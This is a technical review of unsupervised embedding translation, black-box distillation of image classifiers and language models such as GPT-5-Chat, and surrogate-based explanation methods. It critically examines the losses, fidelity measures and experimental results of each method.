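The translator has five parts, all small neural networks. Input adapters $A_1$ and $A_2$ convert each encoder's embeddings to a common format, a shared network $T$ maps them into a shared latent space, and output adapters $B_1$ and $B_2$ convert the result back into each encoder's space. Combining the parts gives two translations and two reconstructions:

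$$F_1 = B_2 \circ T \circ A_1, \qquad F_2 = B_1 \circ T \circ A_2$$

$$R_1 = B_1 \circ T \circ A_1, \qquad R_2 = B_2 \circ T \circ A_2$$

$F_1$ takes an embedding from encoder 1 to encoder 2, and $F_2$ goes the other way.

Four discriminators use the usual adversarial loss. Two compare translated embeddings with genuine ones, one in each encoder's space. The other two work on the shared latent vectors and push the translator to make vectors from the two encoders indistinguishable. No discriminator receives two embeddings of the same text, so all four can only match distributions. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial losses alone don't guarantee that a translation preserves meaning, and they add three other losses.

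Reconstruction requires an embedding to survive a trip into the shared space and back to its own encoder's space. With $x$ for embeddings from encoder 1 and $y$ for embeddings from encoder 2,

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert R_1(x) - x \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_y \lVert R_2(y) - y \rVert^2$$

Cycle consistency, the round-trip condition described earlier, applies here in both directions:

$$L_{\text{CC}} = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert F_2(F_1(x)) - x \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_y \lVert F_1(F_2(y)) - y \rVert^2$$

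The last loss, vector space preservation, concerns the similarities between embeddings. For batches of $B$ embeddings from each encoder, the paper gives it as

$$L_{\text{VSP}} = \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\big(x_i \cdot x_j - F_2(y_i)\cdot F_2(y_j)\big)^2 + \big(y_i \cdot y_j - F_1(x_i)\cdot F_1(x_j)\big)^2\Big]$$

As written, this formula compares the similarity of two texts with that of two unrelated ones, because the $x$ and $y$ batches come from different texts. The translator could do no better on this loss than to give every pair the same average similarity. The loss takes its name from earlier work on word vectors, which kept each pair's relation close to what it was before the vectors changed. The version that serves the stated purpose is therefore probably $(x_i \cdot x_j - F_1(x_i)\cdot F_1(x_j))^2$, which compares the same two texts before and after translation.

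A variant of the four-input example shows what each loss contributes. Suppose one encoder gives four texts the embeddings −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the other encoder gives them the same four values in an unknown order. All 24 one-to-one translations satisfy the discriminators. They also satisfy cycle consistency, because any rearrangement can be undone, and reconstruction does not constrain the pairing. Preserving the products $x_i x_j$ leaves only two translations, one that keeps every value and one that flips every sign. If the values were −2, −1, 1 and 3, only the first would remain, because flipping the signs would produce −3, which the discriminator would reject.

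That translation is correct only if the two encoders arrange the texts alike. If the second encoder gave the four texts 1, −2, 2 and −1, like the shuffled surrogate earlier, the correct translation would change the product for the first two texts from 2 to −2. The geometry loss would then penalize the correct translation.

### What happens when a loss is missing

Jha and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and retrained a translator from GTE to GTR, two encoders built on different pretrained language models. They tested each version on batches of 8,192 texts. For each translated embedding, they ranked GTR's embeddings of all the texts in the batch by cosine similarity and recorded the rank of the one for the same text. Random guessing gives a mean rank of about 4,096.

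| Version | Mean cosine | Right text ranked first | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.75 | 91% | 2.6 |
| No geometry loss | 0.58 | 0% | 4,197 |
| No cycle consistency | 0.50 | 0% | 3,941 |
| Neither of these losses | 0.47 | 0% | 3,365 |
| No discriminators on the shared space | 0.49 | 0% | 3,897 |
| Complete method, untuned settings | 0.50 | 0% | 4,012 |

The version with neither loss is the closest to adversarial training alone, though it still uses reconstruction. It fails completely, as the four-input example would suggest.

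The table is weaker evidence that every part is necessary. The complete method fails just as badly with untuned settings, so some of the reduced versions might have worked if tuned separately. Luck may also have contributed, since only 3 of 15 runs of the complete method succeeded in a separate test between unrelated encoders. Jha and colleagues report 25 fully trained models in total, which seems to leave one model for each row of the table. At a success rate of one in five, four single runs would all fail about 41% of the time even with nothing removed. The 15 runs used shorter training, though, so the success rate for full runs may be higher.

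### Results on five encoders

In the main experiment, Jha and colleagues trained a translator for every ordered pair of five encoders (GTR, GTE, E5, Stella and Granite). The training data for each pair were one encoder's embeddings of a million passages and the other encoder's embeddings of a million different passages, all from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. On new text from the same collection, the mean cosine similarity between the translated and correct embeddings ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 across pairs, and the correct text ranked first among 8,192 candidates for 82% to 100% of texts.

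Six of the 20 translations barely tested vec2vec. GTE, E5 and Stella all build on the language model BERT, and their embeddings were already so compatible that the untranslated vectors ranked the right text first at least 99% of the time. vec2vec's main achievement is in the other 14 translations, where untranslated vectors did no better than chance but vec2vec ranked the right text first between 82% and 100% of the time.

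The translator also needed plenty of data. With a million GTR embeddings but only 10,000 from GTE, it ranked the right text first 1% of the time. With 50,000 from GTE, it did so 81% of the time. Many image classifiers have training sets of about that size, so a researcher could plausibly collect enough latent vectors from such a classifier.

Translations involving CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, were much less reliable. The rate of first-place matches ranged from 72% when translating CLIP embeddings to Granite to 0% between CLIP and GTE in both directions.

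### A high cosine with no correct matches

Jha and colleagues compared vec2vec with optimal transport, which matches two collections of vectors so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible. They gave this baseline an easier task, since both collections came from the same texts and only the order was unknown. Its cosine similarities were often as good as vec2vec's.

| Translation and texts | Method | Mean cosine | Right text ranked first | Mean rank |
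|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTE, Natural Questions | Optimal transport | 0.85 | 0% | 2,680 |
| | vec2vec | 0.87 | 95% | 1.2 |
| GTR to E5, Natural Questions | Optimal transport | 0.83 | 0% | 3,888 |
| | vec2vec | 0.83 | 84% | 2.9 |
| GTR to E5, medical records | Optimal transport | 0.93 | 0% | 4,010 |
| | vec2vec | 0.82 | 1% | 1,414 |

For Granite to GTE, one method almost always finds the right text and another never does, though their cosine similarities differ by only 0.02. On the medical records, the method with the much higher cosine similarity does no better than chance.

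The likely reason is that an encoder's embeddings all point in roughly the same direction. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, reports that the average embedding accounts for about 30% to 70% of the length of each vector. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and consists of a shared part of length 0.7 plus an individual part at right angles to it. A translator that returned the shared part for every input would score a cosine of 0.7. The transport baseline probably does nearly this, because its translation is a weighted average of candidate embeddings, and averaging many candidates cancels out their individual parts.

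The results on medical records matter most for anyone considering this method for a classifier. The GTR-to-E5 translator found 84% of texts in familiar material but only 1% of the medical records. Its cosine fell only from 0.83 to 0.82, so monitoring the cosine would not have revealed the failure. Tweets also differ from Wikipedia, but the translator did better on them. It ranked the correct tweet first among 800 in 53% of cases, and most other model pairs stayed above 90%.

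Jha and colleagues also tested whether tools for the destination encoder work on translated vectors, much as an explainer would apply tools for a surrogate to its target. They compared the translated embedding of each medical record with embeddings of 2,673 disease descriptions, and counted a success if any of the ten closest was correct. Translating GTR embeddings to GTE gave a success rate of 28%, compared with 5% without translation and 100% for GTE's own embeddings of the records. Between GTE and Stella, which were already compatible, translation lowered the success rate from 83% to 68%.

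### Picking a run without an answer key

Because adversarial training is unstable, Jha and colleagues trained from several random starting points and kept the best run. For encoders built on the same language model, 14 of 15 runs ranked the correct text first at least 80% of the time within ten passes through the data, compared with 3 of 15 for unrelated encoders. At the lower rate, a researcher would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. Full runs took one to seven days each on a graphics processor.

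Without paired examples, a researcher also can't count correct matches to tell which run succeeded. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, addressed this problem when aligning vectors computed from the brain activity of eight people who had viewed different photographs. They produced ten candidate rotations for each ordered pair of people, then chose the set for which translating from person $s$ to $t$ and on to $u$ came closest to translating straight from $s$ to $u$. This test is stricter than a round trip between two spaces, since independent mistakes are unlikely to agree. On 515 photographs that all eight people had seen, the chosen rotations ranked the matching photograph first 78% of the time, compared with 88% for rotations fitted to paired data. Applied to networks, the test needs at least three, so a researcher with one target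 would have to train two or more surrogates.

### The same job without a discriminator

Dar's mini-vec2vec replaces the adversarial training with a sequence of standard geometric steps. It assumes that one encoder's space is roughly a rotation of the other's.

1. Subtract the average embedding in each space and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Group each encoder's embeddings into 20 clusters, and tabulate the cosine similarities $S^A$ and $S^B$ between cluster centres within each space.
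3. Find the pairing $\pi$ of clusters that makes the two tables agree best, by maximising $\sum_{i,j} S^A_{ij}\,S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$.
4. Repeat the clustering and pairing 30 times, and describe each embedding by its similarities to all the matched centres.
5. Pair each source embedding with the average of the 50 destination embeddings whose descriptions are most similar, and fit the best rotation to these provisional pairs.
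6. Rotate the source embeddings, pair them with their new nearest neighbours, refit, and repeat up to about 100 times. A final round of clustering corrects remaining errors.

The two collections don't overlap, so the provisional pairs never match a text with itself. The paired texts only have to be similar enough on average to produce the correct rotation.

On the same 20 translations, mini-vec2vec ranked the right text first 96% to 100% of the time, and it equalled or beat vec2vec's published figures on 18 of them. For GTR to E5, it reached 98%, compared with vec2vec's 84%. It used 60,000 texts instead of two million, and each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. It can also fail, though less badly than vec2vec. Between GTR and GTE, some runs settled at about 90% until Dar raised the number of clusters to 30.

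*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), a later comparison, supports this, finding mini-vec2vec nearly perfect on average and vec2vec unstable. For Granite to E5, vec2vec's mean rank was 4,186, no better than guessing, while mini-vec2vec's was 1.0. Jha and colleagues had reported a mean rank of 1.1 for vec2vec on the same pair. The two results are compatible because many vec2vec runs fail between unrelated encoders, but they make the method hard to rely on.

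Training the discriminators therefore seems to have been a compute-heavy way to find something close to a rotation. Both methods work because the two spaces resemble each other.

### How much geometry do networks share?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, whatever their architecture or training data. Jha and colleagues argue for a stronger version, in which networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data become similar enough that a translation between their representations can be learned without paired examples. Their results support this for several text encoders, but less strongly for CLIP.

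Researchers disagree about how far the similarity extends. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects similarity scores for network width and for the practice of picking the best-matching layers. After the correction, most of the evidence for convergence in overall geometry disappears, but inputs that are close neighbours in one model still tend to be close neighbours in another. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that which inputs are neighbours is more consistent across models than how far apart they are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a genuine signal, so overall convergence remains an open question.

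Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, found a similar pattern in text encoders. They measured the distance between pairs of texts in two encoders' spaces. On one collection, the two distances had a correlation above 0.8 for texts that were close together and nearly zero for texts that were far apart. The agreement was also much weaker for encoders trained without a contrastive objective, which pulls related examples together and pushes unrelated ones apart.

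Mini-vec2vec can succeed with a rotation, which preserves every distance, because its translations only need to be closer to the right embedding than to the others. After subtracting the average, their cosines with the correct vectors are only 0.49 to 0.71, but the other 8,191 texts are further away. Similarly, matching the brain scans had a 78% success rate, although different people's tables of distances had a correlation of only 0.63. A match good enough to identify an input may be too imprecise to show why a classifier scored it as it did.

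### Classifiers with unusual geometry

Unpaired alignment works for some ordinary classifiers. In *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) trained pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture. Using latent vectors for 1,024 images, but not the pairing between them, they searched for the rotation that best aligned one network's vectors with the other's. They then stitched the networks together with that rotation and measured the accuracy.

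| Images | Rotation fitted to pairs | Rotation found without pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.79% | 96.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.48% | 72.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.51% | 31.20% |

These figures come from the best-scoring of 50 restarts. Many restarts got stuck in false alignments, but on CIFAR-10 the highest-scoring ones also had high stitching accuracy, so a good restart could be chosen by its score, without paired examples. Both networks appear to have processed the same 1,024 images, which makes the two collections more alike than vec2vec's. Stitching is also a lenient test, because a rotation could pass it by matching the right clusters even if it mixed up the images within each one.

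Narayanaswamy and colleagues suspect that success depends on the latent space having little symmetry. A classifier's latent space could be highly symmetric. If its ten classes formed identical, equally spaced clusters, a rotation could swap any of them without changing the overall shape, and over 3.6 million pairings of clusters would fit equally well. Real classifiers usually keep some asymmetry, because a cat resembles a dog more than a truck, and unpaired alignment has to rely on such differences.

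A target can also differ from its surrogate because the two models learned different things. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained models learn the same representation up to a rotation if their data depict the same world and their training treats the same states of that world as related. A classifier that learned from mislabelled images, or that relies on background colour, treats different states as related than a normal classifier does, so the theorem does not imply that their geometries match.

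In *IsoVec* (2022), unsupervised matching of word vectors between two languages found no correct translations when the vectors came from different training algorithms and the English vectors were trained on more data or on text from a different domain. Matching worked again when one set of vectors was trained with an extra loss that made its geometry resemble the other's. Someone training a surrogate could try the same, but they would need to know enough about the target's geometry to imitate it.

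With vec2vec, a mismatch could also be hard to notice, because its discriminators penalise any translation that doesn't look like a normal embedding in the destination space. If a target represented some inputs in a way the surrogate never does, training would push the translator to turn those vectors into ordinary-looking ones. An explainer would then find a familiar pattern in the surrogate for the same inputs that the target represented unusually.

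A good alignment can expose a difference between two networks. Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained one MNIST classifier without any zeros, aligned it with a normal one, and measured how close each of the normal network's vectors was to the other network's vectors. The vectors for zeros stood out because they had almost no neighbours. The alignment used paired images, so the experiment doesn't show that an unpaired method would have found the difference.

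Even a handful of pairs would make these methods much more reliable. Chen and colleagues started from 15 known pairs and repeatedly added the best-supported matches. They recovered 80% to 96% of the shared texts across five pairs of encoders whose text collections only partly overlapped. A researcher who can run the target on a few dozen known inputs should do so, and set some of the pairs aside to check the translation on the kinds of input that need explaining.

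## Surrogates trained from a classifier's outputs alone

vec2vec and feature discriminators both need latent vectors from the target. A target behind a web service usually returns only class scores or final answers, and matching these can't fix a surrogate's latents, because the read-out discards much of what the target's latents contain. Researchers have still found uses for adversarial training at these access levels. They have trained generators to produce inputs on which the two models disagree, used a generator as an approximate inverse of the target, and trained discriminators on the outputs themselves.

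Model extraction is the copying of a model through its query interface. Model owners regard it as a security risk because a copy can compete with the original service, and an attacker can study the copy privately to find weaknesses in the original. Owners therefore have reason to limit queries or return less detailed outputs, which also restricts researchers who want to explain the model.

### Generating inputs on which the models disagree

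Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, wanted to distill classifiers whose training data is unavailable. One of their examples is Facebook's DeepFace, which learned from four million confidential user images. They replaced the data with a generator $G$, a small network that turns a list $u$ of 100 random numbers into an image. Training pulls the divergence between the two models' class probabilities in opposite directions:

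$$\min_{S}\,\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid G(u))\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid G(u))\big)\Big]$$

Each round updates the generator once to increase the disagreement, then updates the surrogate ten times to reduce it on the same images. The generator must then produce new images on which the models differ. For CIFAR-10, training ran for 80,000 rounds.

This method uses adversarial training only to generate the input images. Both models classify the same image, and the loss compares their outputs directly, without a discriminator. The pairing problem in the four-input example therefore doesn't arise.

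The generated images start as coarse textures and soon become fine patterns that mean nothing to a person. Surrogates trained to agree with the target on these images also learned to classify real photographs. The best one scored 89.71% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.73% for its target. Micaelli and Storkey also distilled surrogates from 2,000 real images, for six pairs of target and surrogate. The generated images gave higher accuracy for three pairs and lower accuracy for the other three. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the surrogate reached 94.06% without real images and 95.88% with all 73,000.

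As before, these accuracies only put an upper limit on how often the models agree. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the surrogate scored 83.69%, 11 points below the same target, so the two disagreed on at least 11% of the test images.

### What the generator needs from the target

The method needs no data, but it does need access to the inside of the target. To update the generator, training has to know how the divergence changes with each pixel of the image $x$:

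$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial x} = \sum_j \log\frac{p_T(j\mid x)}{p_S(j\mid x)}\,\frac{\partial p_T(j\mid x)}{\partial x} \;-\; \sum_j \frac{p_T(j\mid x)}{p_S(j\mid x)}\,\frac{\partial p_S(j\mid x)}{\partial x}$$

The first sum contains the gradient of the target's probabilities, and computing this gradient normally requires backpropagation through the target. A researcher with query access could estimate it by changing one input number at a time and querying the target after each change. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, so this would take about 3,072 extra queries per image at every generator update.

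The main results also depend on the target's activations. Micaelli and Storkey added a loss that compares the two networks' attention maps at several layers. Without it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about two points on average. Only the surrogate's basic update, which compares class probabilities on a given image, works with a target that returns nothing but scores.

| Part of the method | Access to the target |
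|---|---|
| Surrogate's update on probabilities | Class scores |
| Surrogate's attention loss | Internal activations |
| Generator's update | Gradients through the target |

Micaelli and Storkey list model extraction as a separate problem, made harder by the lack of access to the model's internals, and they don't present their own method as a black-box one.

### Agreement on the way to a decision boundary

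Their most useful result for explanation is a new measure of fidelity. It starts from a real test image that both models assign to the same class. For each other class $j$, the procedure changes the image in $K = 100$ steps, each of which follows the surrogate's gradient towards $j$. After every step it records the probability that each model gives to $j$. The mean transition error is the average gap between those probabilities over $n$ images, $C - 1$ other classes and $K$ steps:

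$$\text{MTE} = \frac{1}{n(C-1)K}\sum_{x,\,j,\,k}\big|\,p_S(j\mid x_{j,k}) - p_T(j\mid x_{j,k})\,\big|$$

Here $x_{j,k}$ is the image after $k$ steps towards class $j$. An error of 0 would mean that every change had the same effect on the target's probability of $j$ as on the surrogate's.

| Dataset | Surrogate trained on generated images | Surrogate distilled from real images |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.09 | 0.64 |
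| CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.68 |

Many explanations identify a small change to the input that would have changed the answer. A researcher who used the surrogate distilled from real images to find such changes would often have been wrong about the target. For several images, one model's probability of the new class stayed at zero while the other's rose. The surrogate trained on generated images was much more reliable for this purpose, even though distillation from real images gave higher accuracy on SVHN.

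Transition error is measured by following only the surrogate's gradients, so it doesn't test whether changes that would alter the target's answer also alter the surrogate's. Its size also depends on the number and length of the steps. The evaluation has no unrelated network for comparison. Training on the generator's images may have made the surrogate harder to fool, so that only larger changes to the image altered its answer, and those might have altered any classifier's answer. Measuring the transition error between the surrogate and an independently trained network would show how much of the agreement is specific to the target.

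None of this shows whether the surrogate's latents match the target's. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, was pleasantly surprised that the surrogate's features transferred about as well as the target's. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse the surrogate, but two networks can have different features that are equally useful. The reviewer also guessed that the method might work less well on larger datasets.

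### A generator as the target's inverse

*Aligning Logits Generatively for Principled Black-Box Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces Mapping-Emulation Knowledge Distillation, a two-step method for targets that really are closed. It assumes a small device that holds some unlabelled images and can query a large classifier on a server, which returns either class probabilities or just the top class.

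1. Train a generator and a discriminator on the device's own images. The generator's input is a random vector with one number per class, the same length as the target's list of scores. The server classifies the generated images, and an extra loss gives more weight to those it classifies confidently.
2. Freeze the generator and use its images to train the surrogate. Both models score each generated image $x$, and each list of scores then goes into the generator as if it were a random vector. The surrogate learns to make the two resulting images alike.

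The loss in the second step is

$$L = \big\lVert\, G\big(a_S(x)/\tau\big) - G\big(a_T(x)/\tau\big) \big\rVert_1 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $a_S$ and $a_T$ are the models' scores and $\tau$ is a temperature. The second term is ordinary distillation from scores. Neither term needs gradients from the target. The device sends only generated images to the server, which Ma and colleagues regard as a way to protect its owner's photographs.

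The paper calls the space of class scores the "latent space", so its claims about aligning latent spaces concern outputs, not internal activations. Its main theorem is that if the two generated images become identical for every input, the surrogate's scores become equal to the target's. The proof assumes that the generator roughly preserves distances, so that different lists of scores always produce different images. The paper cites the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for this, but the lemma establishes only that such a map exists for any finite set of points, not that a trained generator is one.

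Ma and colleagues' own description of the generator conflicts with the assumption. They divide the score space into cells and say that the generator maps each cell to a single image. Two different lists of scores in the same cell would then give an image loss of zero. They use this to explain why high temperatures hurt accuracy, since dividing by a large $\tau$ brings the lists closer together, so they are more likely to share a cell.

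Their definitions are also too weak for explanation. They call two models equivalent if the Wasserstein distance between the models' collections of outputs is zero, which would make the shuffled surrogate in the four-input example equivalent to its target. They call a generator the target's inverse if its images have the same distribution as real ones, which doesn't involve the target. No loss in the first step requires the target to return the vector an image was made from. When the server returns only the top class, the confidence weight is 1 for every image, so the target has no influence on the generator. The method avoids the pairing problem anyway, because its second step compares the two models on the same image.

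### Accuracy with and without probabilities

For the main tests, Ma and colleagues used 10,000 unlabelled images and 50,000 queries. The table gives accuracy for three of their pairs.

| Dataset and networks | Target | Surrogate, from probabilities | Surrogate, from top class only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 to VGG-11 | 94.15% | 87.27% | 87.25% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-13 to VGG-11 | 74.68% | 64.76% | 64.72% |
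| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-110 to MobileNet | 60.71% | 54.93% | 54.71% |

Ma and colleagues report an improvement of 5 to 10 points over other black-box methods on the harder datasets, but the version with probabilities gained only 1.3 to 4.7 points over the best earlier method for each pair on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet. It is also unclear how much the inverse generator contributes. On CIFAR-100 with another pair of networks, the image loss alone gave 56.28%, and adding the ordinary score loss raised this to 67.07%. The main ablations don't test the score loss alone on the same generated images, so they don't show how much the image loss adds.

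The last two columns are almost equal, although one surrogate received the target's probabilities and the other received only its top class. We therefore can't use accuracy to determine whether a surrogate has learned how the target ranks the less likely classes.

Another experiment shows the difference between accuracy and fidelity even more clearly. Ma and colleagues trained a target on about 500,000 computer-generated images of digits, then distilled it using photographs of house numbers from SVHN. The target scored 74.37% on the photographs and the surrogate scored 86.45%. The higher accuracy is useful for reading house numbers, but it means the two models disagreed on at least 12% of the test photographs. A surrogate trained with an earlier method, which the paper used for comparison, scored 90.15%, so it must have disagreed with the target on at least 15.7%. Both surrogates lack many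 of the target's errors, which makes them less useful for studying why the target fails on photographs.

### A discriminator for generated text

A language model is also a kind of classifier, since at each step it assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, but commercial services often return only the finished text. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a discriminator to distill such a model, a method they call Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). Their target was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and their surrogates were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

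The discriminator $D$ starts as a copy of the surrogate with an added output that gives one number for a prompt and response together. With $y_T$ for the target's response and $y_S$ for the surrogate's, the objective is

$$\max_{S}\,\min_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(D(x, y_T) - D(x, y_S)\big)\Big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The discriminator learns to score the target's response higher, and the surrogate learns to produce responses that raise its own score. Because the discriminator receives the prompt, a fluent answer to the wrong question doesn't pass as the target's.

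Backpropagation can't pass through the choice of discrete words, so the surrogate is trained by reinforcement learning. It writes eight responses to a prompt, the discriminator scores them, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. Before this, the surrogate is trained for one pass through the data to imitate the target's responses directly, while the discriminator trains on the same data. Without this initial training of the discriminator, a 7-billion-parameter surrogate did no better than one trained by imitation alone.

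Ye and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's responses to about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a set of real chatbot conversations. They tested the surrogates on new prompts, using GPT-4o to rate the surrogates' answers against its own. A score of 50 means parity with GPT-4o. The table shows the results for the largest surrogate, Qwen2.5-14B, on LMSYS-Chat and on Dolly, a set of instructions from a different source.

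| Model | LMSYS score | LMSYS length (tokens) | Dolly score | Dolly length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, the target | 51.7 | 329 | 49.8 | 149 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before distillation | 50.0 | 322 | 49.1 | 202 |
| After imitation | 50.6 | 319 | 48.2 | 151 |
| After GAD | 52.1 | 439 | 50.4 | 263 |

The surrogate trained with GAD scored slightly higher than its target on both sets. People who compared responses also usually preferred GAD's to those of the imitation-trained surrogates. These results measure quality, though, and the range is narrow. On another test set, Qwen2.5-14B already scored 50.0 before distillation, compared with 49.9 for GPT-5-Chat.

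The surrogate trained by imitation shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat's responses than the GAD surrogate did, but received a lower score. Ye and colleagues conclude that imitation memorises local phrases while GAD picks up the target's overall style. That may be true, but response length is also part of style, and imitation matched it more closely. GAD's responses were a third longer than the target's on LMSYS-Chat and 77% longer on Dolly. At the adversarial optimum, the surrogate's responses would have the same distribution as the target's, including their lengths, so GAD's training stopped well short of that optimum.

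A small experiment with artificial data suggests that GAD also loses fidelity by leaving out some of the target's behaviour. The target's outputs formed several peaks, and the surrogate could represent only one. Imitation spread the surrogate's probability over all the peaks, while GAD concentrated it on those the surrogate could reach. Ye and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a small model does better to give a few good kinds of answer than a blend of many. When the surrogate is meant to explain the target, however, this has the same drawback as mode collapse, because the surrogate doesn't reproduce some of what the target does.

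### Steadier and cheaper successors

GAD works only while the discriminator keeps learning. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the surrogate soon learned to score highly without resembling the target. After about 300 steps, it produced responses of up to 1,300 tokens.

Continual updates can also make the discriminator forget mistakes that the surrogate has temporarily stopped making, if it trains only on the surrogate's latest responses. To address this, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons and draws half of each discriminator batch from it. The surrogate still learns only from its new responses. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once, compared with six times for GAD. Average scores were 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than GAD's across two surrogates, with three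 different language models as judges.

Their experiments also show how much such scores depend on the judge. For the Qwen surrogate, GAD's average advantage over imitation was 1.9 points with Gemma-3-27B as the judge and 0.1 points with Qwen3.5-27B.

The paper's main theorem gives the score that an ideal discriminator would assign:

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p_T(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of the surrogate responses used to train the discriminator, and $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. Suppose the target gives response A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the surrogate does the reverse. If all the surrogate responses in the batch are new, A's score exceeds B's by $\log 16$, about 2.77. If half of them come from a pool with equal numbers of A and B, the gap is about 2.01, so the feedback to the surrogate is less extreme.

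The pool slightly reduces fidelity. Once the surrogate itself reaches 80% and 20%, the gap should be zero, but with the same pool it would still be about 0.77, pushing the surrogate past the target. The effect fades as newer responses replace the old ones.

*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed the discriminator. The surrogate answers every training prompt once before distillation. After a short warm-up on the target's responses, a standard method called direct preference optimisation makes those responses more likely relative to the surrogate's original ones. SODA equalled or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 combinations of surrogate and test. For a 7-billion-parameter surrogate, it took about 4 hours instead of 40 and used 27% less memory.

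SODA's loss has the same form as the discriminator's, so the theorem also shows where ideal training would lead. If $q_0$ is the surrogate before distillation and $q_w$ the surrogate after the warm-up, the result is

$$q_S(y\mid x) \;\propto\; q_w(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_T(y\mid x)}{q_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ lets the surrogate move further from $q_w$. Suppose the surrogate originally gave A and B equally often, and the warm-up has already made it match the target's 80% and 20%. With $\beta = 1$, further training would take it to 94% and 6%, and a smaller $\beta$ would take it further still. The method exaggerates whatever distinguishes the target from the original surrogate. This may help explain how an 8-billion-parameter surrogate scored 51.6 on one test where GPT-5-Chat scored 49.7, and it makes SODA a poor choice for copying the target's exact behaviour.

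### Evidence about the latents

The theorem also limits what a surrogate can learn from a discriminator that receives only outputs. The ideal discriminator's score depends only on how likely each model is to produce each response, so two targets with the same output probabilities would give the surrogate identical feedback, however different their activations were. If the surrogate's latents come to resemble the target's, the cause must be something else, such as a similar architecture or similar training data.

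Chen, Wang and colleagues used CKA on 200 prompts to compare the last-layer activations of a distilled Llama-3.1-8B with those of the same model before distillation. CKA was 0.44 for SODA, much lower than for imitation or GAD, which they interpret as a deeper reorganisation of the model. This comparison measures how much the surrogate's activations changed. They could not test whether the activations became more like GPT-5-Chat's, because they could not record that model's activations.

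A surrogate's latents can be compared with the target's when the target is open. Ye and colleagues also distilled Qwen2.5-14B into two Llama models with GAD, using only its text, and GAD scored higher than imitation in seven of eight tests. Anyone can download Qwen2.5-14B and record its activations, so researchers could measure debiased CKA between each surrogate and Qwen before and after training to see whether learning from text had made their latents more alike. A surrogate distilled from some other model would be a suitable baseline. The result is hard to predict, because earlier comparisons found that distillation from scores often raised CKA in image classifiers but lowered it in language models. A researcher who wants to explain a closed model through such a surrogate could first run the whole procedure on an open model and check the explanations directly.

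## Explanations drawn from a surrogate's latent space

Many explanations of image classifiers use a latent space that the classifier itself never computes. Researchers train a separate network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, then test which changes to those numbers change the classifier's output. How much this reveals about the classifier depends on where the latent space comes from.

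### A handwritten nine in four numbers

*Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) introduced an explainer called ABELE. It needs only the target's final answers, but it must be able to query the target with its own images. ABELE uses an adversarial autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses images, a decoder that reconstructs them, and a discriminator. The discriminator receives nothing from the target and compares the encoder's vectors with random vectors from a distribution chosen in advance. This trains the encoder to fill the latent space in a regular way, so that new points in it also decode to plausible images.

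To explain why a target classified an MNIST image as a nine, ABELE works as follows.

1. The encoder $E$ turns the image's 784 pixels into four numbers, $u = E(x)$.
2. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the best, generates points near $u$ on both sides of the target's decision. ABELE discards any point that the discriminator rates below 0.5.
3. The decoder $G$ turns each remaining point into an image, and the target classifies it.
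4. A decision tree $c$ learns to predict the target's answers from the four numbers.
5. The path that $u$ follows through the tree gives a rule for "nine". The counter-rules are the paths to other answers that break the fewest of its conditions.
6. ABELE decodes random points that satisfy the rule, which gives examples, and points that satisfy a counter-rule, which gives counter-examples.
7. For each pixel, the saliency map records the median difference between the original image and the examples.

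One example for a nine looked much like a four, but the target still classified it as a nine because the top of the loop was closed. In the counter-examples, a gap at the top changed the classification to four, and a thinner lower part changed it to seven. A person can learn from these pictures roughly where the target's classification changes.

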